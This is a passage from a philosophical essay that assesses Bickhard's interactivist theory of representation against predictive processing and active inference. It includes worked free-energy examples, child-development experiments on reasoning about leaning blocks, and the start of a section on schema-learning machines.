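Bickhard's worry about observers is more serious. De Jaegher and Di Paolo say that two systems are correlated when their behaviour is more coherent than expected. If everyone on a busy road is walking in the same direction, an observer may suspect that something, such as a demonstration, is coordinating them. Bickhard asks who does the expecting, and argues that such labels describe behaviour from outside without explaining what happens inside the walkers. An enactivist could replace the observer's expectation with a statistical baseline, such as how often people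 on that road walk the same way by chance. That would make the correlation objective, but it wouldn't explain how any of the walkers keeps in step.

Bickhard argues that people who coordinate rely on what they learned in the past, and that what they learned could be wrong. Their reliance on it therefore has a truth value, which makes it representational. But reliance isn't enough for representation, since circulation relies on the heart without representing it. Bickhard needs his stronger condition, that the system marks an outcome and can register its absence. Someone who holds out a hand for a handshake that never comes plainly meets this condition. An enactivist could accept this description and still decline to call the person's readiness for the handshake true or false. Bickhard thinks his account of representing is consistent with the basic intuitions of enactivism. This claim has some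 merit, because most enactivist arguments attack stored descriptions and inner stand-ins, which he also rejects.

### Prediction error, precision and free energy

Predictive processing instead traces back to Hermann von Helmholtz, a nineteenth-century scientist who thought that perceiving is a kind of unconscious inference from sensations to their causes. In the modern version, the brain predicts its sensory input using a generative model, which specifies what input various causes would produce. The difference between the actual and predicted input is the prediction error. Many versions have several levels, each of which predicts the activity of the level below and receives back only what it failed to predict.

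How much an error should count depends on how reliable the signal is. The theory measures reliability by precision, which is one divided by the variance, so a signal that scatters widely has low precision. Suppose the brain expects a ruler to have a bend of $m$ and the eyes indicate a bend of $o$. If the expectation has precision $w_m$ and the signal has precision $w_o$, the best estimate, assuming that both follow bell curves, is

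$$m + \frac{w_o}{w_o + w_m}\,(o - m).$$

Suppose the expected bend is 0 and the observed bend is 6 millimetres. In good light the signal might be three times as precise as the expectation, which makes the estimate 4.5 millimetres. In fog it might be only a third as precise, so the same error moves the estimate only to 1.5 millimetres.

On this theory, seeing a ruler as straight means that the model has inferred that a straight edge caused the input, and it predicts that the pattern will stay the same if the eye scans along the edge. Seeing a spot as red means inferring that a red surface, in the present light, caused the input. If the response to a supposedly red spot halfway out is 6 and the next is 5 instead of the predicted 2, the error shifts the model towards orange at the centre.

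A system can be wrong about the world even when its prediction error is small. In thick fog, or at a glance from across a room, a slightly bent ruler may produce nearly the same input as a straight one, so the false estimate "straight" produces almost no error. In interactivism, an indication can likewise be false without the system detecting the error.

The British neuroscientist Karl Friston generalised these ideas in what he called the free-energy principle. Its central quantity, variational free energy, scores how well the brain's current estimate accounts for an observation. Let $s$ be the hidden cause, $o$ the observation, $q(s)$ the probabilities that the brain currently assigns to the causes, and $p$ the probabilities in its generative model. Then

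$$F = \sum_s q(s)\,\ln\frac{q(s)}{p(o,s)} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big] - \ln p(o).$$

The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the brain's probabilities are from the ones it ought to have after the observation, and is zero when they match. The term $-\ln p(o)$, called surprise, measures how improbable the observation is under the model, and need not involve any feeling of surprise.

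Suppose the model starts with equal probabilities that a ruler is straight or slightly bent. A short scan would leave the pattern unchanged nine times in ten if the ruler is straight, and three times in ten if it is bent. The overall probability of an unchanged pattern is therefore 0.6, and this is what the brain observes. If the brain keeps its probabilities at one half, $F$ is 0.65. If it raises the probability of "straight" to 0.75, as it should, $F$ falls to 0.51, which is the surprise alone. Adjusting the probabilities further can't lower $F$, but acting can lower it on later occasions by changing what the brain observes.

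Active inference is Friston's theory of both perception and action. In a 2026 review of the textbook *Active Inference*, by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston, Lundh explains that even reaching for a cup begins with a prediction of the bodily sensations of grasping it. The arm then moves so that the prediction comes true.

| | Interactivism | Sensorimotor contingency theory | Predictive processing |
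|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing a line as straight | anticipating that a scan would leave the internal pattern unchanged | practical grasp of how the input would behave during a scan | predicting the input that a straight edge would cause |
| Seeing a spot as red | anticipating how the responses would change as the eye moves | practical grasp of how the input changes as the eye moves over red | predicting the input that a red surface would cause in this light |
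| What counts as error | a false indication, whether or not the eye makes the scan | a skill applied to the wrong case, with no truth value of its own | a mismatch with the input and, on most readings, a false estimate of its cause |
| Representation | yes, the anticipation itself | no inner picture of the scene | usually yes, in the generative model, though enactive readings disagree |
| Source of the norm | the system's need to maintain itself | largely left open | expectations that keep the organism in states where it can survive |

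### Why the rat leaves the grid

Bickhard objects that in predictive processing the brain predicts its inputs, whereas in his theory each part of the brain anticipates the course of its own activity. He accepts that this often makes no difference. For example, an animal gradually stops responding to a repeated sound, and both theories explain this by saying that the brain has come to anticipate the sound. If a part of the brain only registers inputs, anticipating its own activity amounts to predicting those inputs.

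Bickhard thinks the theories differ in the case of a rat that hears a tone signalling an electric shock from the floor. A rat that only tried to predict its inputs could stay where it was and predict the pain correctly. On his account, the rat can't settle for this, because the nervous system does not get used to pain as it does to a repeated sound. The pain keeps disrupting whatever the rat's brain is doing, and the rat can restore smooth anticipation only by getting off the floor.

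A well-known objection to Friston's principle is that people who want to avoid surprise should find a dark room and stay there. Lundh reports the reply that surprise depends on the organism's own model. A person who enters a dark room expects to be able to see and so turns on the light, while animals adapted to caves have other models and do live in the dark. Lundh finds this reply convincing, but Bickhard doesn't, because people sometimes want darkness, for instance to sleep or hide, and each exception seems to require another expectation.

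Active inference has a more exact answer. It scores a whole course of action, called a policy, by the observations that the policy would probably bring. For a policy $\pi$, this expected free energy is

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln p(o\mid C)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid\pi)\big]\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the observations that the policy might lead to. $C$ stands for the organism's preferences, expressed as probabilities, so a preferred observation has a high $p(o\mid C)$. The other average is the amount the organism can expect to learn about hidden causes. The organism favours policies with a low $G$, which are those it expects to lead to preferred observations or to new information about hidden causes.

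In the example of the ruler that may be straight or bent, suppose the observer doesn't care whether the pattern changes. If the observer stares at one point, the input is perfectly predictable but the observer learns nothing, so $G$ is 0.69. The result of a scan is less predictable, but it provides 0.21 units of information on average, which lowers $G$ to 0.49, so the observer scans. Staring at one point is a small-scale version of the dark room, and a system that minimises expected free energy has a reason to leave it.

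Similarly, suppose the rat's preferences assign a probability of 0.01 to feeling a shock and 0.99 to not feeling one. If it knows exactly what will happen either way, it has nothing to learn, and $G$ depends on preference alone. The rat correctly predicts a shock if it stays, so staying scores $-\ln 0.01$, or about 4.6. Leaving scores $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01, so the rat leaves.

Bickhard's objection therefore fails against active inference, even if it works against simpler predictive models. The organism uses a policy and its predicted observations to choose what to do, and together these are very close to what Bickhard calls an indication. His outcomes are internal states and Friston's are observations, but this difference is slight when a frog swallows a fly, because the frog's new internal state results partly from signals its throat and stomach send to its brain. The views still differ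 about content, which most predictive theorists take to be the hidden cause, such as a red surface, and Bickhard takes to be the conditions under which the interaction would go as indicated.

### Where preferences come from

The calculation for the rat also supports the stronger part of Bickhard's criticism, that the formula doesn't explain what is bad about shocks. It explains what a rat will do if it prefers to avoid them. If the preferences gave a shock a probability of 0.5, the rat would be indifferent between staying and leaving, and at 0.99 it would stay for the shock. Friston says that evolution supplied the most basic preferences, which are expectations at the top of the hierarchy. Bickhard replies that evolution would have had to supply an absurd number of them, because people who avoid pain also seek out the burn of hot peppers.

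The peppers are a weaker example than he suggests. Preferences can depend on circumstances, and organisms can learn them. To explain why people eat peppers, he has to add that the burn doesn't frighten them. Both theories also need something built in to explain an animal's basic aversions. In his account, evolution presumably made the nervous system resist getting used to pain.

The objection to calling preferences expectations still stands. A starving frog that expects to be fed, in the ordinary sense of "expects", is mistaken, while one that merely wants to be fed isn't mistaken about anything. Lundh raises a similar objection to Parr, Pezzulo and Friston's claim that an organism has an "implicit optimism bias" because it believes that the states it prefers are likely to occur. He doubts that a bacterium can have beliefs about what is likely. He also notes that they distinguish a descriptive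 and a prescriptive side to a model's fit with the world, which seems to acknowledge that values aren't beliefs. A defender can reply that "belief" here means only a probability in an equation. That avoids crediting bacteria with opinions, but then the equation can't by itself explain how the bacterium could be wrong.

Bickhard makes a related objection to the word "error". A prediction error is a difference between two signals, and a network that reduces such differences is only settling into a stable state. Weighting the difference by precision changes its size but doesn't make it a mistake.

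Bickhard faced the same problem with the frog's missed flick and answered it by appealing to self-maintenance. Friston can appeal to survival too. In an early version of his argument, organisms tend to avoid surprise because those that let their inputs stray out of bounds died out. Bickhard objects that this makes avoiding surprise a result of evolutionary history, whereas maintaining itself is part of what a living thing is. The textbook claims more directly, in a passage Lundh quotes, that living organisms engage in active inference "in virtue of their existence", which is much nearer to Bickhard's view. But a rock also stays within a narrow range of states, so to find a norm in staying within that range, Friston needs some version of Bickhard's distinction between things that last by themselves and things that need upkeep. Active inference is compatible with that distinction, but neither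 the early argument nor the textbook's claim includes it.

### Whether the generative model is an inner picture

Bickhard's most basic objection is that predictive theories are a form of encodingism, because they start from inputs that supposedly represent something already. He adds that even if the inputs did represent something, it is hard to see how probabilities about them could amount to the idea of a triangle or of justice.

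But the formula for free energy only requires an observation to be more likely given some causes than others. The observation doesn't have to represent anything, so in Bickhard's terms it can be contact without content. His objection applies to those who read more into the theory, such as the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who treats the brain as reasoning from its sensory evidence to a hidden world outside. The philosopher Anderson, who developed the guidance theory with Rosenberg, argues in *Of Bayes and Bullets* that Hohwy's conclusions come from his model of perception and not from predictive processing. Someone can therefore accept the evidence for Bayesian processing and reject Hohwy's conclusions. Anderson proposes instead an account centred on an embodied agent directing its actions at things around it.

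*A tale of two densities* makes a similar case for active inference. It distinguishes Friston's principle from brain-centred theories, which interpreters have often confused with it. On a structural interpretation, the generative model represents the world because its parts are related to each other as things in the world are, like the lines on a street map. The paper favours an enactive interpretation, on which the model's role is to guide the selection of actions. Ecological readings are similar, but emphasise the animal's readiness for what its surroundings allow it to do, such as climbing or hiding.

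If the enactive interpretation is right, "straight" is only a theorist's name for a state of the system, given because the state leads the system to expect an unchanged pattern during a scan. That is almost exactly Bickhard's account of seeing a straight line, and a predictive theorist who wants the state to have content could adopt his account. An enactivist who thinks no content is necessary would accept this description of the state without attributing content to it.

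Supporters of the structural interpretation can still ask how an animal anticipates correctly in situations it has never met. A model whose structure matches its surroundings would explain this, just as a good map explains how a visitor finds a street for the first time. Bickhard discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Cummins, in which a toy car has a slot for a card with a groove in it, and a peg follows the groove and turns the front wheels. If the groove has the same structure as a maze, the car gets through the maze. Bickhard points out that a car that responded to magnetism along the groove, instead of its shape, would get a different structure from the same card. And if the aim were to hit a particular wall, the card that takes the car through the maze would be the wrong one. Resemblance alone therefore doesn't settle what the card represents, but it is still useful, because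 once the car has its peg and its task, the shape of the groove explains why it reaches the exit.

Bickhard also has an anatomical objection. A stack of levels that exchange predictions and errors may fit parts of the visual system, but the brain also has loops that run from the front of the cortex through deeper structures and back. This counts against treating the stack as a plan of the whole brain, but it doesn't affect expected free energy as an account of choice, since the formula doesn't specify the wiring that implements it.

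### Expecting a custom and being bound by it

The argument about norms reappeared in 2020, when Samuel Veissière, Friston and colleagues used the free-energy principle to explain how people acquire a culture. They proposed that people learn largely by coming to expect what others expect of them. Mirski, Bickhard and colleagues (2020), in *Encultured minds, not error reduction minds*, replied that the model can't account for norms that emerge within a culture, and that this failure stems from the theory's foundations.

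A commuter may expect other passengers to push in front of the queue and still think they are wrong to do it. A rude colleague who is unexpectedly polite surprises people without breaking any rule. Surprise and wrongdoing therefore vary independently. Defenders of the model could add preferences to it, such as not being pushed aside or avoiding other people's disapproval. This would explain why people queue, but the model would still have to explain the difference between disliking what somebody does and holding that they had no right to do it.

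Bickhard's alternative starts from the problem that, whenever two people meet, what one can do depends partly on how the other sees the situation, which in turn depends on how the first sees it. When their anticipations fit together, Bickhard says they have a situation convention. The convention may last for only one conversation, as when both people know what "it" refers to, or it may be an institution, such as the procedure for calling a meeting to order. What a speaker says can change the convention, and Bickhard uses this to explain language as a form of interaction.

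This explains how a group can create a social fact that no member could create alone. But it faces a similar difficulty, because two people's anticipations can fit together without either having a duty to the other, as when a mugger and a victim agree about what will happen next. Bickhard can say that people have a stake in the social arrangements that make them who they are, so a breach threatens more than the accuracy of their predictions. He can therefore explain why broken conventions matter to people, which the free-energy account can't do without adding a reason of its own. His account doesn't yet explain why some conventions that people depend on are unjust. Veissière and colleagues answered their commentators together, and in 2021 Mirski and Bickhard published a fuller interactivist account of how children grow into a culture, which also starts from conventions.

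## Whether the model can reach abstract and distant things

The frog's fly, the crow's shell and the walker's coil of rope are all close enough to eat, drop or prod. People also think about things they will never touch, and critics of action-based theories often object that such theories can't explain these thoughts. Applied to interactivism, the argument runs as follows:

1. The interactions open to a system fix the content of its representations.
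2. People think about numbers, extinct animals, distant galaxies and justice.
3. Nobody can interact with any of these.
4. So interactivism covers at most simple perception and action.

Galaxies are the weakest item on the list. An astronomer can't affect a galaxy, but someone looking along a ruler doesn't affect the ruler either. Moving the eye or the telescope changes what the observer sees, and how it changes depends partly on what is out there.

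The argument also assumes that a system can represent only what it interacts with. Bickhard's theory doesn't require this, since the truth of an indication can depend on things that the system never interacts with separately. For example, the truth of the crow's indication that dropping a shell would end in a meal depends on gravity. But the crow doesn't represent gravity in particular, so this doesn't explain how a physicist can represent it.

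Interactivists concede much of the objection. Allen and Bickhard (2018), in *Stage fright*, say that an organism that can interact only with its surroundings can't represent minds, hidden causes, numbers or even the relations between objects. They reply that people can also interact with their own mental processes.

### Representation-hungry problems

In 1994 the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio made a similar complaint about theories that reject inner representations altogether. Supporters of those theories cited simple robots that moved around without representations. Clark and Toribio replied that such robots always had some signal in their surroundings to steer by, and that many problems people solve provide no such signal. They called these problems "representation-hungry".

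In *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, Facchin explains that a problem can be representation-hungry in two ways. Its target may be absent, meaning that the target sends the thinker no usable signal, as with tomorrow morning's coffee. Or its target may be abstract, which for Clark and Toribio means that the target's signals are too varied or unruly to rely on. The pope's belongings are abstract in this sense because a ring and a robe look nothing alike. The number 3 counts as absent because it sends no signals at all.

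Bickhard thinks that minds do represent, so the complaint isn't aimed at him. But he denies that basic representations are stand-ins for things, and stand-ins are the obvious way to explain how someone deals with what is absent. He could try to explain one of Clark and Toribio's own examples without them. Macaques that groom a high-ranking female tend to get her support in fights, and other macaques avoid fighting a monkey they have seen grooming her, even long afterwards. Seeing the grooming may have changed an onlooker's situation knowledge, so that the sight of this monkey no longer indicates an easy win. That indication concerns a fight that could start now, and nothing in the onlooker has to stand for the grooming.

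This explains why the macaque keeps away, but a person could also remember the grooming itself and be wrong about which day it happened. An indication about the next fight doesn't represent the grooming or the day it happened.

Facchin, who rejects inner representations, argues that the challenge rests on the false assumption that the information people need for such tasks is generally missing from their surroundings. If Facchin is right, people need fewer inner states to get their coffee than Clark and Toribio supposed, but Bickhard would still have to explain what makes a thought about tomorrow's coffee true or false.

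### The toy block

Bickhard's account of objects starts with a child's toy block. The child can look at the front, turn the block over to look at the back, chew it or drop it. Any of these interactions can lead to any other through suitable steps in between. If $W$ is the set of interactions the block offers, and $a \to b$ means that some chain of interactions leads from $a$ to $b$, then

$$a \to b \ \text{ and } \ b \to a \quad \text{for all } a, b \in W.$$

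The set $W$ also stays reachable after many changes. When somebody puts the block in the toy box, the child can still get back to all of $W$ by walking over and opening the lid, though the chain is longer. Burning or crushing the block leaves no chain back to $W$. On this account, seeing something as a block means having such a web of indications, even after one glance.

Children have to learn which changes leave the web of anticipated interactions intact. Allen and Bickhard use this to explain why infants who can keep track of an object behind a screen may lose track of it inside a container or under a cover. They think that by about age two, children can follow chains of interactions that lead through another room.

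A child receives no signal from a block in a closed toy box, so the block is absent in Clark and Toribio's sense. Interactivism can therefore handle at least one representation-hungry problem. The child can also be wrong about the block, for instance if a brother has taken it, and can find this out by opening the box.

A child who knows that the block has burned no longer expects to find it anywhere, yet can still think about it and miss it. If representing the block consists in having the web of anticipated interactions, it is unclear how the child can still think about it. This limit also matters for the account's treatment of everything further away.

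A two-year-old treats the block as something that lasts but, according to *Beyond the mirror* (2024), doesn't represent its permanence. Permanence is a property of how the whole web holds together, and the child can't interact with that. A second level of knowing is meant to fill this gap.

### The number three

For numbers, Bickhard imagines a system that tries an action three times before moving on to something else. A child might twist the lid of a jar three times and then hand the jar to a parent. The child's anticipations concern the lid, not the number of twists, but the routine is still an instance of three.

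Bickhard then adds another system that interacts with the first much as the first interacts with the world. The coupled machines of his dissertation make the arrangement easy to write down. Let $s$ be the state of the first level, $r$ the state of the second and $e$ the state of the environment, with $\lambda$ for a machine's output and $\delta$ for its next state, as before. Then

$$s_{t+1} = \delta_1\big(s_t, \lambda_E(e_t), \lambda_2(r_t)\big), \qquad r_{t+1} = \delta_2\big(r_t, \lambda_1(s_t)\big).$$

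The first level is the second level's environment, so the second level can sort the first level's routines by how they respond. The second level has no direct contact with the outside environment.

Bickhard leaves open how the second level would detect threeness, but pairing would work. Suppose the child also has a routine of knocking on a door three times before going away. The second level could run the two routines side by side, one knock for each twist, and end in a state called Same if both finish together. So far it has only differentiated the routines. It acquires content if Same leads it to indicate that pairing the twists with a ball game of three bounces would also end in Same. If the game has changed to four bounces, the indication is false, and the second level can detect the error.

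This seems a good answer to the claim that an interactive system could never begin to represent numbers. The routine has the property, and the system can be right or wrong about it. The system can also apply the property to things outside itself, by pointing at one apple for each twist.

Bickhard's sketch of the number three leaves much of arithmetic unexplained. People know that a billion billion is even, though nobody has a routine with that many steps. Bickhard says that further levels can represent more abstract patterns in the levels below, so a higher level might detect that a rule such as "add one" can always be applied again. But anticipating how one's own routines would run isn't the same as knowing what is true of numbers. Suppose a bookkeeper's routine for adding 7 and 5 reliably ends in 13. An indication that it would end in 13 is true, although the sum is wrong. An interactivist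 needs some way to count that routine as faulty, for example because counting out 7 coins and then 5 more gives a different result. Bickhard's sketch doesn't provide one.

Interactivists approach values in the same way. *Interactivism Imagined* (2026) describes a toddler who, in wanting to please a parent, presupposes social norms without being aware of them. An older child can reflect on that aim and form strategies for it, and a still older one can judge which aims are worth having. At the next level, a person can evaluate the whole system. This might explain how people come to think about fairness in general, instead of just protesting when somebody takes the bigger slice. However, spelling out what a practice presupposes doesn't settle whether it is just, since even slaveholders could have described the norms of slavery accurately.

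### Talking about what isn't there

Most people know about dodos and galaxies because others have told them, so an account of language should help the theory explain how people represent such things. Bickhard holds that an utterance acts on a situation convention, which is people's shared understanding of the situation they are in. He thinks the simpler idea, that speakers act directly on each other's minds, would make it hard to explain how understanding a command differs from obeying it, or how understanding a statement differs from believing it.

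If $c$ is the shared situation before an utterance $u$, the result is a new situation:

$$c' = u(c).$$

The same words can therefore do different things in different situations. Bickhard uses a sentence from the linguist Barbara Partee, which says that a man who gave his paycheck to his wife was wiser than one who gave "it" to his mistress. The "it" repeats the instruction "find his paycheck", but "his" now refers to the second man, so the instruction leads to his paycheck rather than the first man's.

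On this view, truth belongs to the representations in the shared situation that results from an utterance, not to the utterance itself. Similarly, adding one produces numbers that are odd or even, but the operation is neither. The view also bears on grammar, because to change a shared situation a speaker has to pick out some part of it and specify the change, which already gives something like a subject and a predicate. Bickhard uses this against Noam Chomsky's argument that children must be born with constraints on possible grammars because their surroundings can't supply them. If such constraints follow from what sentences are used for, children could discover them through failures to communicate. This shows that Chomsky's argument overlooked a possibility, but not that children learn grammar this way.

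A toddler's early "no!" already works as an interaction, because it gets somebody to stop. *Beyond the mirror* accepts that a toddler can chat about clouds and pets, but says a full conversation about absent things, including the hidden causes of what they do, requires reflection.

Talking about a distant or extinct thing involves interactions that can go wrong. If a parent says that dodos couldn't fly and a child replies that one flew away, the child can expect a correction. But these interactions test whether the child agrees with other speakers, not whether the speakers are right about dodos. If everybody shared the same mistake, the conversation would go just as smoothly. Bickhard says that situation conventions can represent the world, but something other than the conversation has to explain how this convention represents dodos.

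### What knowing levels predict about children

Psychologists can test predictions drawn from the hierarchy of knowing levels. Since each level interacts with the one below, no child can skip a level. Allen and Bickhard hold that the move from the first level to the second also requires the brain to mature, because one part of it has to become able to interact with processes in another. New abilities that depend on reflection should therefore appear at about the same age in very different domains. Later levels need no such change and can develop at different times in different domains.

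The theory doesn't predict that age. Interactivists settled on about four based on evidence that includes the finding that children begin to understand at around that age that other people can have false beliefs. In a standard test, a character puts a cake somewhere and leaves, someone else moves the cake, and the child has to say where the character will look for it.

More surprisingly, interactivism predicts that children who cannot yet reflect will be unable to reason about a relation between two ordinary objects, such as each holding the other up. They could still learn to handle any particular arrangement by practice, so a test has to use one that is new to them.

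Bickhard devised such a test in the 1970s, and Allen and Bickhard recruited 74 American children aged three to five to take it, three of whom declined to play. An experimenter held a toy block tilted on its edge and asked whether it would fall or stay up when released. After it fell, the experimenter did the same with another block on the opposite side, then leaned the two blocks against each other and asked again. Each child did this with small blocks, large blocks and sheets of cardboard. To pass, a child had to get at least two of the three leaning questions right, and an answer counted only if the child had also been right about the single objects.

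A harder version used three blocks. The experimenter pinched two together so that one leaned on the third and the other had no support, asked what each would do, and then repeated this with the two blocks glued together. The children also did three false-belief tasks, with the following results.

| Age | Passed leaning blocks | Passed harder version | Passed false-belief tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
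| 3 | 12 of 27 | 1 of 22 | 2 of 24 |
| 4 | 17 of 20 | 6 of 19 | 9 of 21 |
| 5 | 20 of 23 | 16 of 23 | 20 of 23 |

Performance on the basic test improves greatly between ages three and four, then levels off. *Beyond the mirror* summarizes this as three-year-olds failing, which is too strong when 12 of 27 passed. Some of the 12 may have been guessing, since a child who knew that single blocks fall and guessed on the last question would pass half the time. But ten of the 27 scored zero, about three times as many as guessing would produce, so many of the younger children probably did expect the leaning blocks to fall.

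### Replication in Istanbul and rival explanations

In *Age 4 transitions*, Allen, Çelik and Bickhard (2021) repeated the basic test with 72 children in Istanbul. They also counted the answers about single blocks, giving a score out of nine. The average was 6.2 at age three, 8.1 at four and 8.5 at five. They fitted two straight lines to the scores and estimated that the bend came at just under three years and eleven months, with a margin of about four or five months either way.

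Four-year-olds were already close to full marks, so the bend doesn't by itself show a sudden change. Steady improvement would also produce a bend once children reached the top of the scale. A harder test of the same ability would help distinguish a sudden change from steady improvement.

A new test called Candy Monster used different materials. The experimenter put three coloured "candies" into a clear tube and explained that one end was too sharp for a toy monster's mouth, so the tube had to be turned round. The child had to say in what order the monster would eat the candies after the turn. About 40% of three-year-olds passed, compared with about 90% of four- and five-year-olds. Children who did well on one test tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.46. This fell to 0.25 after allowing for age and was 0.29 after also allowing for the control tests described below. Two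 further tests, in which children predicted the shape of an elastic band after some pegs were removed, showed no similar jump and no link with leaning blocks after allowing for age. Allen and colleagues conclude that these two tests don't measure reflection.

Several other theories also expect changes at about four:

- Josef Perner holds that children become able to represent representations as such, so they understand that a belief or a signpost can be wrong. Allen and Bickhard reply that leaning blocks don't represent anything.
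- Philip Zelazo holds that children become able to combine conflicting rules under a higher one, such as "sort by colour in this game and by shape in that one". A child might likewise have to set aside the rule that tilted blocks fall.
- Graeme Halford and colleagues hold that children can handle more relations at once. They say that false-belief tasks involve three related items, which would explain why these come late, but leaning blocks seem to involve only two, which children should manage by the age of two.

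A simpler possibility is that younger children, having just said "fall" twice, can't stop themselves from saying it again. To test this and related ideas, the Istanbul study included a test of inhibition (saying "day" to a picture of the moon), a memory test and Zelazo's card-sorting task. None was significantly related to performance on the leaning blocks after allowing for age. More than two thirds of the children who first got the leaning question wrong still got it wrong after seeing the blocks stay up.

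Interactivists' interpretation of these correlations is a weak point. In the American study, children who succeeded with leaning blocks also tended to succeed on false-belief tasks, but for the basic version, controlling for age largely removed the correlation, which fell from 0.41 to 0.16. This contradicted one of Allen and Bickhard's predictions. They suggest that controlling for age also removes the effect of reflection, which develops with age, so a shared ability could still explain the original correlation. Yet when the correlations with card sorting and inhibition disappeared in the same way in Istanbul, Allen and colleagues concluded that those tasks measure something different. The same statistical pattern can't support a shared ability in one case and count against it in the other without some further reason.

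The harder version did better, still correlating at 0.33 with false-belief performance after controlling for age. But it also demands more memory and attention, so the correlation may not be due to reflection.

*Beyond the mirror* reports that Japanese children pass the moved-object false-belief task at six or later, and suggests that this reflects how people in Japan talk about social relations. This is compatible with the theory, because reflection only makes it possible to learn such things. For the same reason, late success in one area doesn't count against the theory, which makes the predicted timing harder to test.

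The experiments moderately support the claim that many children become able to reason about an unfamiliar relation between objects at around age four. They give much weaker support to the claim that this happens because one part of the mind starts to interact with another. Neither study asked children to explain their answers, and Allen and colleagues recommend that future studies do so.

### Past events, particles and rival theories

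Even if people can reflect on their own processes, they still have to think about things that are neither within reach nor part of themselves. A particular dodo that died on Mauritius in 1650 had either an odd or an even number of feathers, but nobody counted them and the body has rotted. Someone who guesses "odd" is either right or wrong, but no interaction available to anyone today would turn out differently depending on which.

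If the content of the guess consists of conditions on present interactions, "odd" and "even" have the same content, which can't be right. Bickhard's truth condition for indications, however, doesn't say that the environment has to be the present one. With $i$ for counting the feathers and $O$ for the internal state of having reached an odd number, the guess could be true on the condition that

$$\mathrm{out}(i, e_{1650}) \in O.$$

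In words, a count carried out in 1650 would have come out odd. This gives the right answer, but it doesn't explain why the guess is about that bird at that time. A frog's indication is about the pond in front of it because the tongue flick would take place there, whereas nobody's counting would take place in 1650.

A causal link, such as a sailor's report passed down through books, might explain how a representation can be about something distant. But Bickhard argues against using causal links this way. Brain activity caused by seeing a table is also causally linked to the light in front of the eyes, the table yesterday, the making of the table and everything before that, back to the Big Bang. He asks which of these links represents. The same question applies to the sailor's report, which is linked to the bird, its parents and the ship.

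*Interactivism Imagined* cites a passage in which Bickhard describes imaginative "memories" that anticipate future or counterfactual episodes. Such memories might explain how somebody can mentally run through a count that will never happen. But the paper says that the model doesn't yet explicitly explain imagination. And a person who imagines a dodo still has to connect the imagined bird with a real one.

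Invisible particles are easier for the model to handle in one respect, because physicists can interact with them through instruments. Bickhard counts reading sonar as perception in a broad sense, and reading a neutrino detector could count too. A click in the detector may come from a neutrino or from radioactivity in the surrounding rock. A physicist may anticipate that extra shielding will reduce the clicks from the rock but not from neutrinos. Her web of indications then begins to separate the two sources, much as turning a block over separates it from a painted card.

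The model has difficulty explaining how people can think about a particle before anyone can detect it. The physicist Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930 because some radioactive decays seemed to lose energy, and nobody detected one until 1956. Niels Bohr was willing to consider that energy might not be conserved in such decays. Both ideas led physicists to expect the same missing energy in the measurements they could make at first, although only Pauli's was about a particle. An interactivist can say that the two proposals differed in what they indicated about future experiments. This answer is reasonable, provided that content depends on interactions that would be possible with other equipment, not just on those open to the thinker at the time.

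That answer fails for theories that agree about every possible experiment. In Newton's physics, the whole universe might be at rest or drifting through space at a constant speed, and no measurement could ever reveal which. If $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the sets of environments in which everything would go as each theory indicates, then $K_1 = K_2$, so the theories have the same content. Many physicists would accept this, because they think there is no fact about absolute rest. But the problem returns with a particle that affects nothing, because such a particle either exists or doesn't, and no interaction depends on which.

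An interactivist could deny that there is any fact in such cases. This would bring interactivism close to the view of the logical positivists, who held that a claim nobody could test has no factual meaning. Alternatively, the interactivist could appeal to a higher level of knowing, which could distinguish the theories because they lead to different sentences and calculations. That would explain how one person can have two different thoughts, but not how one thought could be true and the other false.

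### Critics and Bickhard's answers

The psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith proposed that children turn implicit knowledge into explicit knowledge by recoding it in new formats. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that every representation is explicit about something, so there is no implicit content to make explicit. This objection bears on the whole idea of levels. Allen and Bickhard agree with him about encodings, since the letter S and its Morse code form, three dots, are equally explicit. They reply that anticipations are different, because they have presuppositions that nothing in the system represents explicitly.

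*Beyond the mirror* uses this to criticize Zelazo. It argues that if reflection only feeds existing representations back through the system, the result is a new selection or combination of old content. In the interactivist model, by contrast, reflection makes available something the child never represented before, such as the permanence of a block. Lundh likewise reports that on Bickhard's account conscious reflection can make presuppositions explicit.

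This answer works better for numbers than for blocks. Being an instance of three is a property of a routine inside the child, which a second level could examine directly. But permanence is a property of the block, and the second level can examine only the child's web of anticipations. If a brother secretly burned the block, that web would stay the same, so an indication about the web would be true while the thought that the block still exists would be false. To represent the block's permanence, the second level would have to use the first to test the world, for example by anticipating what would happen if the child searched the toy box. Bickhard's theory allows for this, but the step from knowing one's own anticipations to knowing about the block needs a separate explanation.

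Bickhard says that his examples, the toy block and the number three, "don't begin to exhaust" what a theory of representation must address. He offers them as evidence that the model has the resources to go further. That is enough to answer the claim that an interactive theory could never deal with abstract things. But Clark and Toribio said only that their opponents hadn't yet explained thoughts about absent and abstract things, not that they never could. Even with Bickhard's sketches, interactivism has largely yet to explain thoughts about a particular past event or an undetectable particle.

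## Machines that learn to predict the results of their own actions

Interactivism best explains representations of things within reach, and most robots and game-playing programs deal only with such things. Many of these machines learn to predict the results of their own actions, which is close to what Bickhard means by an indication. None of them maintains itself as a bacterium does, so they can have representations only on the architectural reading. That reading requires a machine to choose its actions by the outcomes it marks as available in its situation. To detect its own errors, the machine must also register, while running, that such an outcome did not occur.

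### Schemas and rhythms

In 1991, the computer scientist Gary Drescher described an early program of this kind, called the schema mechanism. Each schema is a prediction that a particular action, taken in a particular context, would bring about a particular result. For example, one schema might predict that closing the hand when a toy is seen beside it would lead to a feeling of contact. Like one of the frog's indications, a schema marks an interaction as available without starting it.

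The results of actions are hard to discover because most actions usually lead to nothing in particular. *Towards Self-constructive Artificial Intelligence* (Corbacho, 2019) describes Drescher's solution, marginal attribution, which can find results that are rare overall but reliable under certain conditions. Suppose closing the hand leads to contact in only two of a hundred tries, but contact otherwise occurs once in a thousand moments. The action makes contact twenty times more likely, so the mechanism creates a schema for the action and then searches for a context in which it reliably produces contact.

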